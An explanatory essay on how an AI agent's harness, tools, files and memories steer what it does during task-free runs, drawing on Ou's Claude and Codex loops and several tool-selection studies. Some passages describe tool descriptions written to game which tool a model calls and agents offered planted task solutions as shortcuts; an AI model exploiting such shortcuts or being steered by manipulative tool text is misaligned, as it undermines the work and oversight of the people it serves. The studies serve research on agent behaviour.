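# How an AI agent's environment shapes what it does when it has no task

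## An agent with a computer and no assigned task

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model's output triggers actions on a computer, and the results come back to the model as new input. People mostly use agents for a task, such as fixing a bug or booking a trip. In a task-free run, the operator starts the agent without assigning a task, lets it decide what to do, and watches.

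An agent with a computer and no assigned task usually finds something to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents with a repeating cycle and a lasting memory settled into building projects, studying their own workings or developing philosophical ideas. Observers often take such activities as a sign of the model's preferences, meaning a pattern of choice, which implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. The program the model runs in, the computer it uses and the first message it receives also favour some activities over others. For example, a computer with a command line and an empty project folder favours programming.

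### From language model to agent

A language model works on a text, its context. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the model computes a probability. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a context c, is therefore a product:

P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

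Changkun Ou, an engineer and human-AI interaction researcher, describes a model's output as a conditional probability distribution over what to do next (*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, 2026). The model always has a context, even when nobody has asked it for anything, and changing that context changes the distribution.

The harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the program that turns the model into an agent. It starts with a context c₀ that contains instructions and a description of the available tools. The model produces an output a₁, which may include a tool call. A tool call is text in an agreed format that requests an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the action, adds the output and the result o₁ to the context, so that c₁ = (c₀, a₁, o₁), and calls the model again. This repeats until the model answers without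 a tool call, the harness reaches a limit, or someone stops it. By the tenth step, most of the context may be file listings, error messages and the agent's own earlier output, all of which affect what the model produces in the eleventh.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) defines an autonomous agent as a system that operates independently "by completing tasks through a perception-reasoning-action loop without human intervention". This definition includes tasks, but the loop doesn't require them. Without a task, the harness still calls the model, and the model still returns an output, which depends on whatever else is in the context.

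### The parts of a setup

Everything except the model makes up the setup: the harness, the prompts, and the environment, meaning whatever the agent can perceive and act on.

The harness writes the opening message, passes on tool calls, manages memory and determines when a new round starts. It can also contain a plan for idle time. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent was given no task during the session, so it picked jobs from its "built-in patrol and self-improvement routines", under a policy that allowed inspection, reporting, tool-making and reversible maintenance. The agent chose the individual jobs, which the paper presents as self-directed task selection, but the harness had already fixed what kinds of jobs they would be.

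The operating system manages the machine and comes with programs, often including ones that run code. A terminal lets the agent type commands and read the replies as text, which suits a model whose input and output are text. The file system stores what the agent makes, so the agent can find it in a later round. Network access lets the agent go beyond what is already on the machine by downloading software, reading web pages and perhaps contacting people.

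A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do. An operator who trusts the sandbox can stop approving each command, so the agent can then do more unsupervised. Ou (2026) recounts taking this step with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in *Human in the Agentic Loop*, a set of slides from 5 March 2026. Ou first used a sandbox to isolate fully autonomous actions, with permission requests switched off, and then added a "Ralph Loop" to keep the agent working. Various programs are called Ralph. In the version that dabit3 describes in *Ralph*, every iteration starts with a fresh context, and files on the disk serve as memory.

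### From four roles to one agent

Ou's experiment grew out of ordinary software work. Ou had built a platform for coding agents. *Wallfacer*, which Ou wrote under the user name changkun, describes it as a system that runs agents across a task board in isolated sandboxes. The essay of 20 March 2026 reduces the platform to four roles, each filled by an agent. A Strategist proposed a goal, an Executor wrote the code, a Tester checked it, and a Documenter recorded their work. The Strategist then set the next goal.

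Ou let this pipeline run for a week. According to Ou's later essay *Why High-Output Systems Are Often the First to Stop Growing*, it saved a change to the code roughly every hour, but the product stopped growing. The early changes had some substance, but later ones adjusted the format of a log, renamed a variable, or repaired a fault that no user would ever trigger. The Strategist never proposed moving the software from a local machine to the cloud, or any other change that would have taken many rounds. Ou blames the requirement that every round end in code ready to merge, which left no way to suggest stopping work for three weeks while someone rethought the design.

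So Ou began removing roles, first the Documenter and then the Tester. With only a Strategist and an Executor left, the rounds became faster, but nobody checked the results. After about 500 iterations, the program had grown to 60,000 or 70,000 lines. The Strategist called it "massive" and ordered a large reorganisation. The Executor couldn't complete it in one go, and the application stopped working. Later rounds gradually repaired it, but many hidden faults remained.

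In the last step, Ou ran a single agent on a clean computer with no preset goal and told it only to decide for itself what to do. The agent would set a goal, carry it out and restart, then look at what the previous round had left behind and find a new goal. Ou ran 42 iterations with Anthropic's Claude and 42 with OpenAI's Codex. Ou used both the two-role and the single-agent arrangement for these runs, but reports one outcome per model without separating the two arrangements.

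Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a fixed rule makes each cell alive or dead at the next step based on how many of its neighbours are alive. Codex built a to-do app. Ou then repeated the experiment several times, each with a new machine and an empty context, and the themes stayed the same. Claude always wrote the Game of Life, sometimes in Python and occasionally in C or Go.

Ou judged both projects unmaintainable. After 42 rounds, Claude had put everything into one file of tens of thousands of lines. Codex had split its app into a separate front end and back end from the start, but the dependencies between its parts had become impossible to trace.

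Ou interprets each result as a sample from the model's prior, the distribution that remains when no outside goal is present. On this reading, Codex's prior peaks at the most common exercise in programming tutorials. Claude's choice is rarer and may reflect a leaning from training towards self-organising and self-referential things. The explanation of Claude's choice is weaker, because the essay *Game of Life* describes the program as one of the more popular ones for beginners in creative coding. Both models may simply have produced a stock exercise.

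The website *Emergent* (2026) offers slight outside support for a leaning in Claude. In its introductory text, Claude describes being given a blank folder and complete creative freedom by a person. Claude filled the folder with demonstrations of complex behaviour arising from simple rules, citing the Game of Life first. This is a single case, and the person was again inviting Claude to make something on a computer.

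### The 80/20 guideline

Ou ran one further comparison, using only Claude. In one version the agent had no guideline, and in the other Ou asked it to spend roughly 80 per cent of its effort consolidating existing work and 20 per cent exploring new possibilities. Both versions started from the same point and ran for the same number of rounds.

Without the guideline, the agent added a different shallow feature each round, such as a visualisation, then a new way to interact, then a statistics panel. With it, the agent explored cellular automata in more depth. *Laboratory of Babel* (Ben-Gai, 2024) defines these as grid-based models in which simple local rules generate complex patterns. The agent started with the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which is one such model, then moved to more complicated variants and towards simulations in continuous space.

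This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the essay, since the model stayed the same and only one guideline changed. The guideline named no subject, and the subject stayed the same, but the work took a different course over many rounds. The evidence is thin. The reference list in the Substack edition, changkun's *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gives one code repository for each condition, and Ou describes what the agents built but reports no other measure of depth or breadth.

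### What the design leaves open

Ou raises the main objection to the experiment in the essay itself. The agent received a computer with an operating system, a terminal and a file system, which strongly encourages writing code. A fair test would have let the agent write an essay, compose music or do nothing, and this one did not. Ou writes that it is therefore more accurate to say that "the environment had already made most of the choice for it".

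The harness, which Ou has published, supports this. changkun's *ralph* describes "autonomous coding loops" in which the lone agent "chooses one next step and implements it". After each round, the program saves the changes with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. By default it then starts another round until someone interrupts it, so an agent that did nothing would get another turn. The description cites the essay, so this version is later than the experiment, and the original may have differed in detail.

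About half a year later, Ou added a point in *Prior Hidden in the Artifact* that the essay had missed. The original pipeline relied on a task board that Ou had designed while working as an engineer, and it followed a software team's workflow, though Ou had never treated that as a choice. Ou's habits therefore shaped how the agents worked, along with the agents' own habits.

Ou notes several other limitations. Both models had trained on large amounts of code, so the agents might have behaved entirely differently if given a canvas or a robot with sensors instead of a computer. All the runs used the same type of machine and the same model versions. Ou, not the agents, chose which roles to remove, and the four-role account simplifies a more complicated system. The agents never had to secure their own electricity or computing time. Ou also compares the agents with doctoral students and colleagues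 who do well or struggle without direction, but concedes that this comparison is stronger as rhetoric than as evidence.

Ou reports only "multiple" restarts, but the exact number matters. If a model would pick some other theme in 45 per cent of fresh runs, five fresh runs would still all show the same theme about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If thirty fresh runs all showed the same theme, the share of other themes that could be missed this often would fall to about 10 per cent. Only the fresh restarts count as separate choices of theme, because from the second of the 42 iterations onwards the agent started with a half-built Game of Life or to-do app in front of it.

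Ou also didn't systematically control temperature, which sets how far a model's sampling departs from the likeliest option. A low temperature makes a narrow preference look like a fixed habit. If the choice of project is treated as a single draw, a model that picks one project 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent at temperature 1 would pick the first about 98 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1. The changes of programming language in Claude's runs suggest that some randomness remained, so temperature probably doesn't fully explain their consistency, though it could still have hidden a close second choice.

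Another problem with the contrast between Claude and Codex is that the comparison changed both the model and part of the harness. Ou's program runs one model through Claude Code and the other through OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, and each product adds its own instructions and tools. Nine days after the essay, in a note about a different problem, Ou remarked that people outside the companies that make the models have trouble identifying a new model's shortcomings because they use both the model and the harness. The same difficulty applies to identifying a model's habits.

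In the notation above, Ou observed P(Game of Life | Claude, this setup) and P(to-do app | Codex, a somewhat different setup), both apparently high. Calling either result the model's own prior assumes that the probability would stay high if the setup changed, and Ou never ran the agents in a fundamentally different kind of environment. The stable themes are good evidence that something in the combination of model and setup was stable. How much of the outcome did the setup decide, and how could an experimenter find out?

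## How tools, costs, cues and past work steer a choice

A setup can steer an agent without any instruction, through the actions it makes possible. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word affordance for what an environment offers an animal. As Norman explains in *Affordances and Design*, Gibson meant a relationship between the world and an actor, which exists whether or not the actor sees it, knows of it or wants it. For an AI agent, an affordance is an action that an environment makes possible for that particular agent. A folder of sound recordings affords listening only if the model accepts audio. An agent whose model accepts only text can still rename, sort or convert the recordings.

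Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design in a 1988 book. He later wrote that "perceived affordance" would have been the better term, because designers care more about what users believe they can do than about what they can actually do. The distinction also applies to agents. A computer may have a program for writing sheet music, but the agent will use it only if something in the context or the model's training makes it likely to call that program.

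*Signifiers, not affordances*, Norman's 2008 column for ACM Interactions, discusses signifiers, which are any perceivable cues that carry information, whether or not someone put them there on purpose. A late passenger can infer from an empty platform that the train has gone, and a walker can infer from a worn path across a field where other people went. An agent's setup contains deliberate signifiers, such as a tool description, and accidental ones, such as a half-finished script from an earlier round.

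### Four routes from a setup to an activity

A setup can favour an activity by exclusion, by cost and feedback, by suggestion, and by accumulation.

Exclusion means that no tool exists for an activity. An agent that can't produce sound can't play music. On a computer, exclusion is often partial, because an agent that can run code can write a program that draws a picture or synthesises a tune. An observer who classifies activities by the files they leave behind will then count the picture as another programming project.

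Activities also differ in how many steps they take and what feedback the agent gets. When an agent runs code, the computer usually returns output or an error message within seconds. That text enters the context and makes a particular next step likely, such as fixing a bug. When the agent saves an essay, the harness reports only that the file exists. The agent can reread the essay, but the model has to supply all the criticism itself. If the harness keeps calling the model, a program therefore keeps giving the agent more to do, while an essay can look finished after one output.

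Cues in an agent's environment suggest actions by resembling text the model was trained on, which includes many terminal sessions, code repositories and software manuals. In such text, a command usually follows a shell prompt (the short line that shows a terminal is ready for input), and a file named main.py contains Python code. When similar text appears in an agent's context, the model is likely to continue it in a similar way. For example, a tool named run_tests suggests that there is software to test, even if the folder is empty.

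Files, notes and installed programs from one round become part of the agent's setup for the next, so an early choice makes similar choices more likely later, as with the half-built programs in Ou's runs.

### Terminal, files, operating system and network

A terminal rules out activities that need a hand, an ear or a pointer, but an agent can still use it to write prose, such as an essay. The terminal has a stronger effect on the agent's choice because each command returns text at once and the exchange looks like a record of technical work, which suggests doing more of it.

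Work accumulates mainly in the file system, which favours activities that leave something behind. An agent can think about a question for an hour, but unless it writes something down, the next round will start without any trace of the thought. Files are easy to create and revise. A folder's name can also suggest a use, such as software for "src" (a common name for a folder of source code) or correspondence for "letters".

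Many operating systems for servers and developers come with a language interpreter and a text editor but no program for painting or musical notation. An agent may be able to install what is missing, but this takes extra steps and sometimes requires permissions it lacks. The system's welcome message and standard folders also act as cues. Anything the agent installs or schedules remains for later rounds, so time spent programming can leave the machine better equipped for programming.

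Network access can make possible some activities that the operating system alone rules out, but some still take far more time and effort than others. One command can fetch a software library, whereas finding a reader for a poem may require an account, a suitable website and days of waiting. The text of web pages the agent reads enters its context and can suggest new subjects. If the agent publishes something or sends a message, it may get a reply that it can respond to in a later round.

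### A worked example

Suppose that an agent can either write an essay or write a program. Give each option a utility, a number that summarises how strongly the model leans towards it. A two-option logit model turns the utilities into a probability:

P(program) = e^(p + s) / (e^(p + s) + e^w)

Here p is the utility of programming, w is the utility of writing the essay, and s is whatever the setup adds to programming. A language model uses a formula of the same form to turn its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities.

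Suppose the model's own utilities are w = 1.0 for the essay and p = 0.5 for the program. In a setup that adds nothing to either, P(program) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38. The essay ranks higher, but its lead is small, so the agent still programs in about 38 per cent of runs. If the terminal, tools and folder names in another setup add 2 to the utility of programming, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82. The model's own utilities are the same as before, but an observer who saw only this second setup would probably conclude that the model prefers programming.

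The same addition changes the choice most when the options start with similar utilities, and much less when one is far higher. If the essay had a utility of 5.5, the setup would raise programming from 0.7 per cent of runs to 4.7 per cent.

Cost, feedback and suggestion all act through s, while exclusion removes an option altogether. If the example also includes composing music, with a utility of 1.5, the agent composes in about 51 per cent of runs, writes an essay in 31 per cent and programs in 19 per cent. If the agent then loses the means to compose, programming doubles to 38 per cent, although its utility hasn't changed. This calculation assumes that the lost share divides between the remaining options in proportion to their earlier shares, which can be wrong when options resemble each other. An agent that can't compose directly might turn mostly to writing a program that generates a tune,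 and programming's share would then rise above 38 per cent.

To include accumulation, suppose that an activity's utility rises by 0.5 each time the agent does it. In the original two-option example, an agent that programs in the first round then has a 50 per cent chance of programming in the second, compared with 27 per cent if it writes an essay first. Two runs of the same model in the same setup can therefore end up doing different things because of one random early choice.

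### The order and wording of tools

The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers have fitted the same kind of model to real choices between tools. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside programs. They gave five language models requests such as sending an email or placing an order, along with two, three or five tools that could all do the job. In the main comparisons, the tools differed in only one respect, such as the name, the description or the form of the inputs, and the researchers varied the order of the tools.

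When two order-placing tools differed only in the tool's name or its server's name, all five models picked the first one listed in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. Input names could matter far more. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over the original in only 1 to 10 per cent of trials. When the field was named "receiver", they chose it in 35 to 51 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies an account identifier rather than an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field.

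In another experiment, two email tools differed in all these respects at once. For the four models with precise estimates, listing a tool first raised its utility by 0.71 to 2.46, enough to turn an even choice into a 67 to 92 per cent chance of picking that tool. The 2 added in the invented setup is therefore no larger than the effect of list order alone on some models.

A clear need can override these effects. One email tool had an extra field for sending a copy to a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose this tool in 45 to 63 per cent of trials and mostly followed list order. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose it every time, even when it came second. A task-free run contains no such request, so slight cues may have more influence. However, these tools were interchangeable, while writing an essay and writing a program differ in many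 ways that could outweigh list order.

A tool's description can also influence how often a model uses it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that worked identically. When the descriptions were identical too, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent. The researchers then balanced the order and added a sentence to one description that presented the tool as the most effective for its purpose and recommended calling it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven. A programming harness may contain similar text encouraging the use of its code tools, and that text stays in the context when the operator leaves out the task.

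The force of a cue also depends on the model's training. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools. They measured how far the choices departed from an even split with the total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i, and K is the number of tools. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 when averaged over tool identity and list position. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request, but a regression on seven tool features explained less than 40 per cent of the variation. Some favouritism remained when the researchers scrambled names and descriptions.

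Blankenstein and colleagues also trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with information about a single tool. The tool's share rose from 0.6 per cent to 12.2 per cent after a third of the training and ended at 12.8 per cent, still below an even share of 20 per cent. The setup stayed the same, so the change came from the model. What a setup suggests therefore depends on the model's training as well as the setup itself. For example, a shell prompt favours programming only if the model has learned what usually follows one.

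### An added tool and an ignored solution

Tools can affect how an agent treats everything else in its environment. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of agents working on assigned tasks. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench (jobs in a terminal), SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults) and AppWorld (everyday digital chores such as managing emails and calendars). In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command listed in the help text. The researchers recorded whether the solution showed up in the agent's context and whether the agent then acted on it, for example by opening the file or running the command.

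On SWE-Bench Verified, they compared agents that had only bash, a common command shell, with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. They ran two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained further on software tasks, in two harnesses, SWE-agent and Terminus. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent used the planted solution.

| Harness | Model | Shell only | Shell and editing tool |
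|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | gpt-oss-120b | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| SWE-agent | Command A Reasoning | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| Terminus | gpt-oss-120b | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| Terminus | Command A Reasoning | 21.5 | 19.0 |

Under SWE-agent, restricting the agent to a shell roughly doubled its use of the planted solutions it had found. The effect was smaller under Terminus, particularly for Command A Reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, some of the doubling could come from the agent's difficulty with the tasks rather than from the missing editor. Without planted solutions, it solved 5.8 per cent of the tasks with the shell alone and 50.8 per cent with the editor, and an agent that fails at nearly everything may look around more. The reduction from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent under Terminus is easier to attribute to the editor, because success rates with planted solutions were only four points apart.

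Agents with the editor could still open the solution from the shell. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that agents with an editing tool go straight to editing because they learned to do so in training, while agents without one have to examine their files first. The Command A model's additional training did not include the editor, which suggests that the habit came from an earlier stage. Agents that used the solution did so at about the same point in the run with and without the editor, so the editor made agents less likely to use the solution but did not delay its use.

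The same study gives strong evidence that a cue won't always work. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw help text stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.54 per cent of runs, but called the command in 0.53 per cent. The researchers used another model to classify the agents' reasoning in cases where they saw a solution and didn't use it. It found no case, on any of the three sets of tasks, in which the agent suspected a trap. Mostly the agents either didn't mention the solution in their reasoning or mentioned it in passing.

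Giving a file a more conspicuous name didn't make gpt-oss-120b use it more often. On SWE-Bench Verified, the model used a file named SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0 per cent of runs and one named SOLUTION.sh in 8.4 per cent. Wording has large effects on tool selection, but that situation is different because a request to send an email calls for one of the listed tools, whereas an agent can ignore a file and still finish its task.

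Instructions and extra reasoning had more effect than the file name. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest. A message prompting it to reflect when it discovered the solution raised the figure from 37 to 53 per cent. Every agent in the study already had a task and usually a plan for it. An agent with no assigned work to focus on might pay more attention to an unexpected file, but these experiments didn't test that.

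### What an agent never finds

An agent can't choose an option it hasn't discovered. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents with no specific task discovered in unfamiliar text simulations of a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each simulation, the researchers listed places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should find, then calculated the share that an agent found within 100 steps. The prompt told the agents to explore and gather useful information, so they weren't free to do as they liked.

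The small open models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B found only 22.2 and 28.5 per cent of the items on average. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, their coverage fell to 12.6 and 18.8 per cent. In the laboratory, the trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 7.4 steps, compared with 63.4 before training. Narrow exploration isn't a general property of language models, since the larger commercial models GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 covered 49.3 and 89.5 per cent. Agents also explored the household more widely when Ye and colleagues alternated task training with rewards for coverage than when they used task training alone.

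These results suggest that an agent may not find all the alternatives it is given. For example, an agent that stops looking after seven steps may never find the music and drawing programs installed alongside its code interpreter. If it then writes code, this reflects its limited search at least as much as any preference for programming.

### Notes and memories from earlier work

The same study provides a fairly clean test of accumulation, and its results suggest that notes from earlier exploration can change a model's later behaviour for better or worse. Each model explored and summarised what it had learned, and Qwen3-4B then attempted tasks using the summary, so only the source of the notes varied. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points over its rate without notes when it used notes from Claude Opus 4.5. It fell by 2.2 points when Qwen3-4B used notes from its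 own exploration.

Stored text can also affect tasks it isn't relevant to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks together with memories about a user's private life. In a task about merging a large product catalogue, a memory that the user habitually skimmed novels could shift a tool's validation setting from "comprehensive" to "quick". Across 105 scenarios, memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift moved between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings to a worse value, depending on the model. Neutral memories of similar length and detail did so for 5 to 12 per cent.

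Each scenario had only one tool, and the experiment concerned its settings, so it gives no direct evidence about which tool or activity an agent will choose. It was also a stress test, in which the researchers refined each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, with no shared key terms, 85 per cent of the original effect remained with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so matching words don't fully explain the effect.

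Dabas and colleagues found that the drift persisted with three widely used memory programs. These programs often dropped the context of a remark and stored it as a general rule. An agent's notes about its own work could lose their context in the same way. If a note such as "keep the program small and test it often" is saved without mention of the project it referred to, it looks like a standing instruction to program when the next round begins.

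## Default, disposition and preference

Suppose an agent with no task reads a stored note about keeping programs small, then writes a program. An observer could attribute this to the setup's default, a disposition of the model, or a preference. These explanations imply different behavior in other runs, but all three are consistent with the agent writing a program in this one.

An environment default is the activity that a setup makes most likely, whether or not the model would choose it under other conditions. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way under stated conditions, such as writing code when given a terminal and an empty folder. An autonomous preference is a disposition to choose one available option over another even when the setup makes the other the default. For example, a model has an autonomous preference for programming over writing essays if it still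 mostly programs on a computer set up for essays.

This use of "preference" resembles a philosophical view called dispositionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that to desire something is to have suitable dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. Some versions make no reference to conscious experience. On any version, a single run covers only one of the relevant circumstances. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that outputs under sampled conditions "do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them".

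### Evidence for each

An experimenter can identify a default by keeping the same model and changing the setup. If the model stops programming when its terminal and code are replaced with a word processor and a folder of drafts, the programming was probably a default. Running several models in the original setup also helps, because a strong default should affect most of them.

Behavior is evidence of a disposition if it recurs under the same conditions with a fresh context. Ou's restarts suggest that Claude is disposed to build the Game of Life on that kind of machine.

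A preference requires choices among real alternatives, including some in setups that favour the other option.

More than one of these descriptions can be true of the same agent. If an agent programs at a terminal and writes essays in a word processor, programming is the terminal's default and the model has a stable disposition to follow cues from its environment, but it has shown no preference between the two activities.

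### The option-set argument

A sceptic could object that no experiment can isolate a model's preferences:

1. Every choice needs a set of options.
2. The designer of the setup supplies the set.
3. Therefore, no choice reveals the model alone.

The first premise is true even of doing nothing, because that is an option only if the harness allows a run to end or a round to pass without action. The second premise is mostly true. An agent can install software, but only within limits the designer sets.

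A designer can also remove an option without meaning to. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of 24 language models, criticised the common practice of forcing models to pick one of two answers because it hides indifference and uncertainty. When given neutral options in concrete scenarios, many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", where a forced choice would have recorded a preference. Similarly, a harness that restarts an agent until it produces something leaves no way to record that the agent would rather stop.

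The conclusion is true if "alone" means that only the model influenced the choice. But choices may still carry information about the model. A pan balance only compares one object with another, yet an object that outweighs a hundred different things is probably heavy.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose ten setups are built independently, and each is equally likely to favour essays or programs. If the setup fully decides the outcome, each has a 50 per cent chance of producing an essay. If the model writes essays 90 per cent of the time whatever the setup, one essay is only 1.8 times as likely as it would be if the setup decided. Ten essays from ten setups are about 360 times as likely (1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357). Ten essays from a single setup would be much weaker evidence that the model itself favours essays, since a setup that favours them could produce all ten.

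In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) collected many such choices from 20 models. Each trial offered two options, and the model had to carry out the one it picked. In one experiment, every model received 900 pairs of questions drawn from ten categories, such as explaining a concept or recommending a product. The gap between a model's most and least favoured categories was typically large enough for the model to pick the favourite over the least favoured 97 per cent of the time.

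These data also showed a default towards one position in the pair. In six of the 20 models, it was strong enough that the favoured position would win at least 76 per cent of otherwise even choices. Wang and colleagues randomised the positions and estimated this bias separately from the models' leanings towards particular questions. They could therefore distinguish an effect of the format from an effect of the model, even though the designer had supplied every option.

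In another of their experiments, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. A general preference for writing less would affect both kinds of work, so the difference is fairly good evidence of an aversion to tedium. However, all the choices were forced and came in much the same format.

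Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the context of the choice instead. They gave five models the same pairs of options as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and a nuclear war, barely changed between contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

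The finer comparisons were much less stable. On average across the models, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. The bare question's rankings diverged from the rest more than those of any context except the Reddit post, so it wasn't a neutral baseline.

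The option-set argument is therefore too strong for large differences, such as between saving a life and owing money, but it has some force for close comparisons. An agent's choice between writing an essay and writing a program could be close, and if so, a result from a single setup would be weak evidence about the model.

Whether a pattern persists also depends on how much the experimenter changes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) had nine models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The choice of model influenced the results more than the prompt's wording did. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five opening prompts, most of which assigned a persona such as a utilitarian or a taoist. The prompt explained 79 per cent of the variance in value alignment scores, and the model explained 21 per cent. A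 new persona is a much bigger change than a rewording, so a preference that persists when the prompt is reworded may not persist in a different role or on a different kind of computer.

### Training as an imposed environment

A pattern that persists through every change of setup still comes in large part from training, in which developers choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour they reward. In the experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues, further training on text about one tool raised that tool's share of choices about twentyfold. One could object that training is just an earlier environment that someone imposed, so no preference is the model's own.

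This objection combines the question of whether the setup causes an outcome with the question of whether the outcome is the model's own. An experimenter can answer the first by changing the setup, keeping the model fixed, and checking whether the outcome changes, without knowing how the model came to be as it is. If a person speaks French in every room of a house because they grew up in France, the rooms aren't the cause.

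Whether a preference is an agent's own is a question for the philosophy of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as someone whose motives belong to an authentic self and aren't simply imposed from outside. Some philosophers judge a motive's authenticity by its origin, others by whether the person endorses it on reflection. For AI agents, one could also ask only whether the preference is stable.

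#### Origin

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele to show why origin might matter. Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth isn't, so a dean hypnotises Beth until her psychology matches Ann's in the relevant respects. Many people would judge that Ann is autonomous and that Beth's autonomy is now severely impaired, even though only their histories differ.

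Bales doesn't think an external cause is enough to impair autonomy, even though training may look like the dean's hypnosis. Human desires have external causes too. In Bales's account, a creator impairs a being's autonomy by giving it desires in order to make it a willing servant. Bales is writing about possible future AIs that matter morally for their own sake, and the conclusion is controversial even when applied to them. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* defends designing robots that want to serve human ends.

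A stricter test, requiring that nobody else has influenced a preference, would exclude people's preferences too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports a related criticism, that the ideal of the "self-made man" treats people as separate from the social relations they live in.

By Bales's standard, a leaning towards programming would look suspect if developers had trained it in because customers pay for code. An aversion to tedium might meet the standard more easily. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't readily explain it, since companies want models that will do tedious work. But they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't determine where any of the preferences came from. Most outside experimenters also lack this access, which makes it hard to judge preferences by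 their origin.

#### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a desire is a person's own if the person, on reflection, wants to have it. Critics reply that manipulation can shape the reflection as well as the desire. If the reflection needs a further endorsement, that endorsement faces the same problem, and so on with no obvious end.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient wishes. A test based on endorsement would count the obedience as her own, although the reluctance seems at least as much hers. The problem is more direct with an AI agent. If an experimenter asks whether it endorses its choice to program, the same model produces the answer, usually from the same context,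 so a "yes" adds little evidence that the preference is its own.

Colburn's main subject is adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously in response to the options they have. The standard example, from Jon Elster, is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Colburn argues that such preferences undermine autonomy because the influence behind them is covert, meaning the person is necessarily unaware of it. Someone who knowingly cultivates a taste for what is available doesn't have this problem.

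An agent that has no music software and describes programming as its favourite activity resembles the fox in the fable, who dismissed the grapes he couldn't reach. An experimenter can test this by installing the software and starting a fresh run. If the agent now composes, the earlier statement reflected the lack of music software. If it still programs, the lack of music software on that machine wasn't the reason. The model could still have adapted during training, if it practised mostly on computers that offered little besides code.

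#### Stability

Experimenters can measure a preference's stability from behaviour, without access to the training process or reliance on what the agent says about itself. But a stable preference isn't necessarily authentic, since Beth would pass a test of stability if the hypnosis lasted. "Autonomous" in "autonomous preference" therefore refers only to independence from the current setup.

### Preferences constructed while choosing

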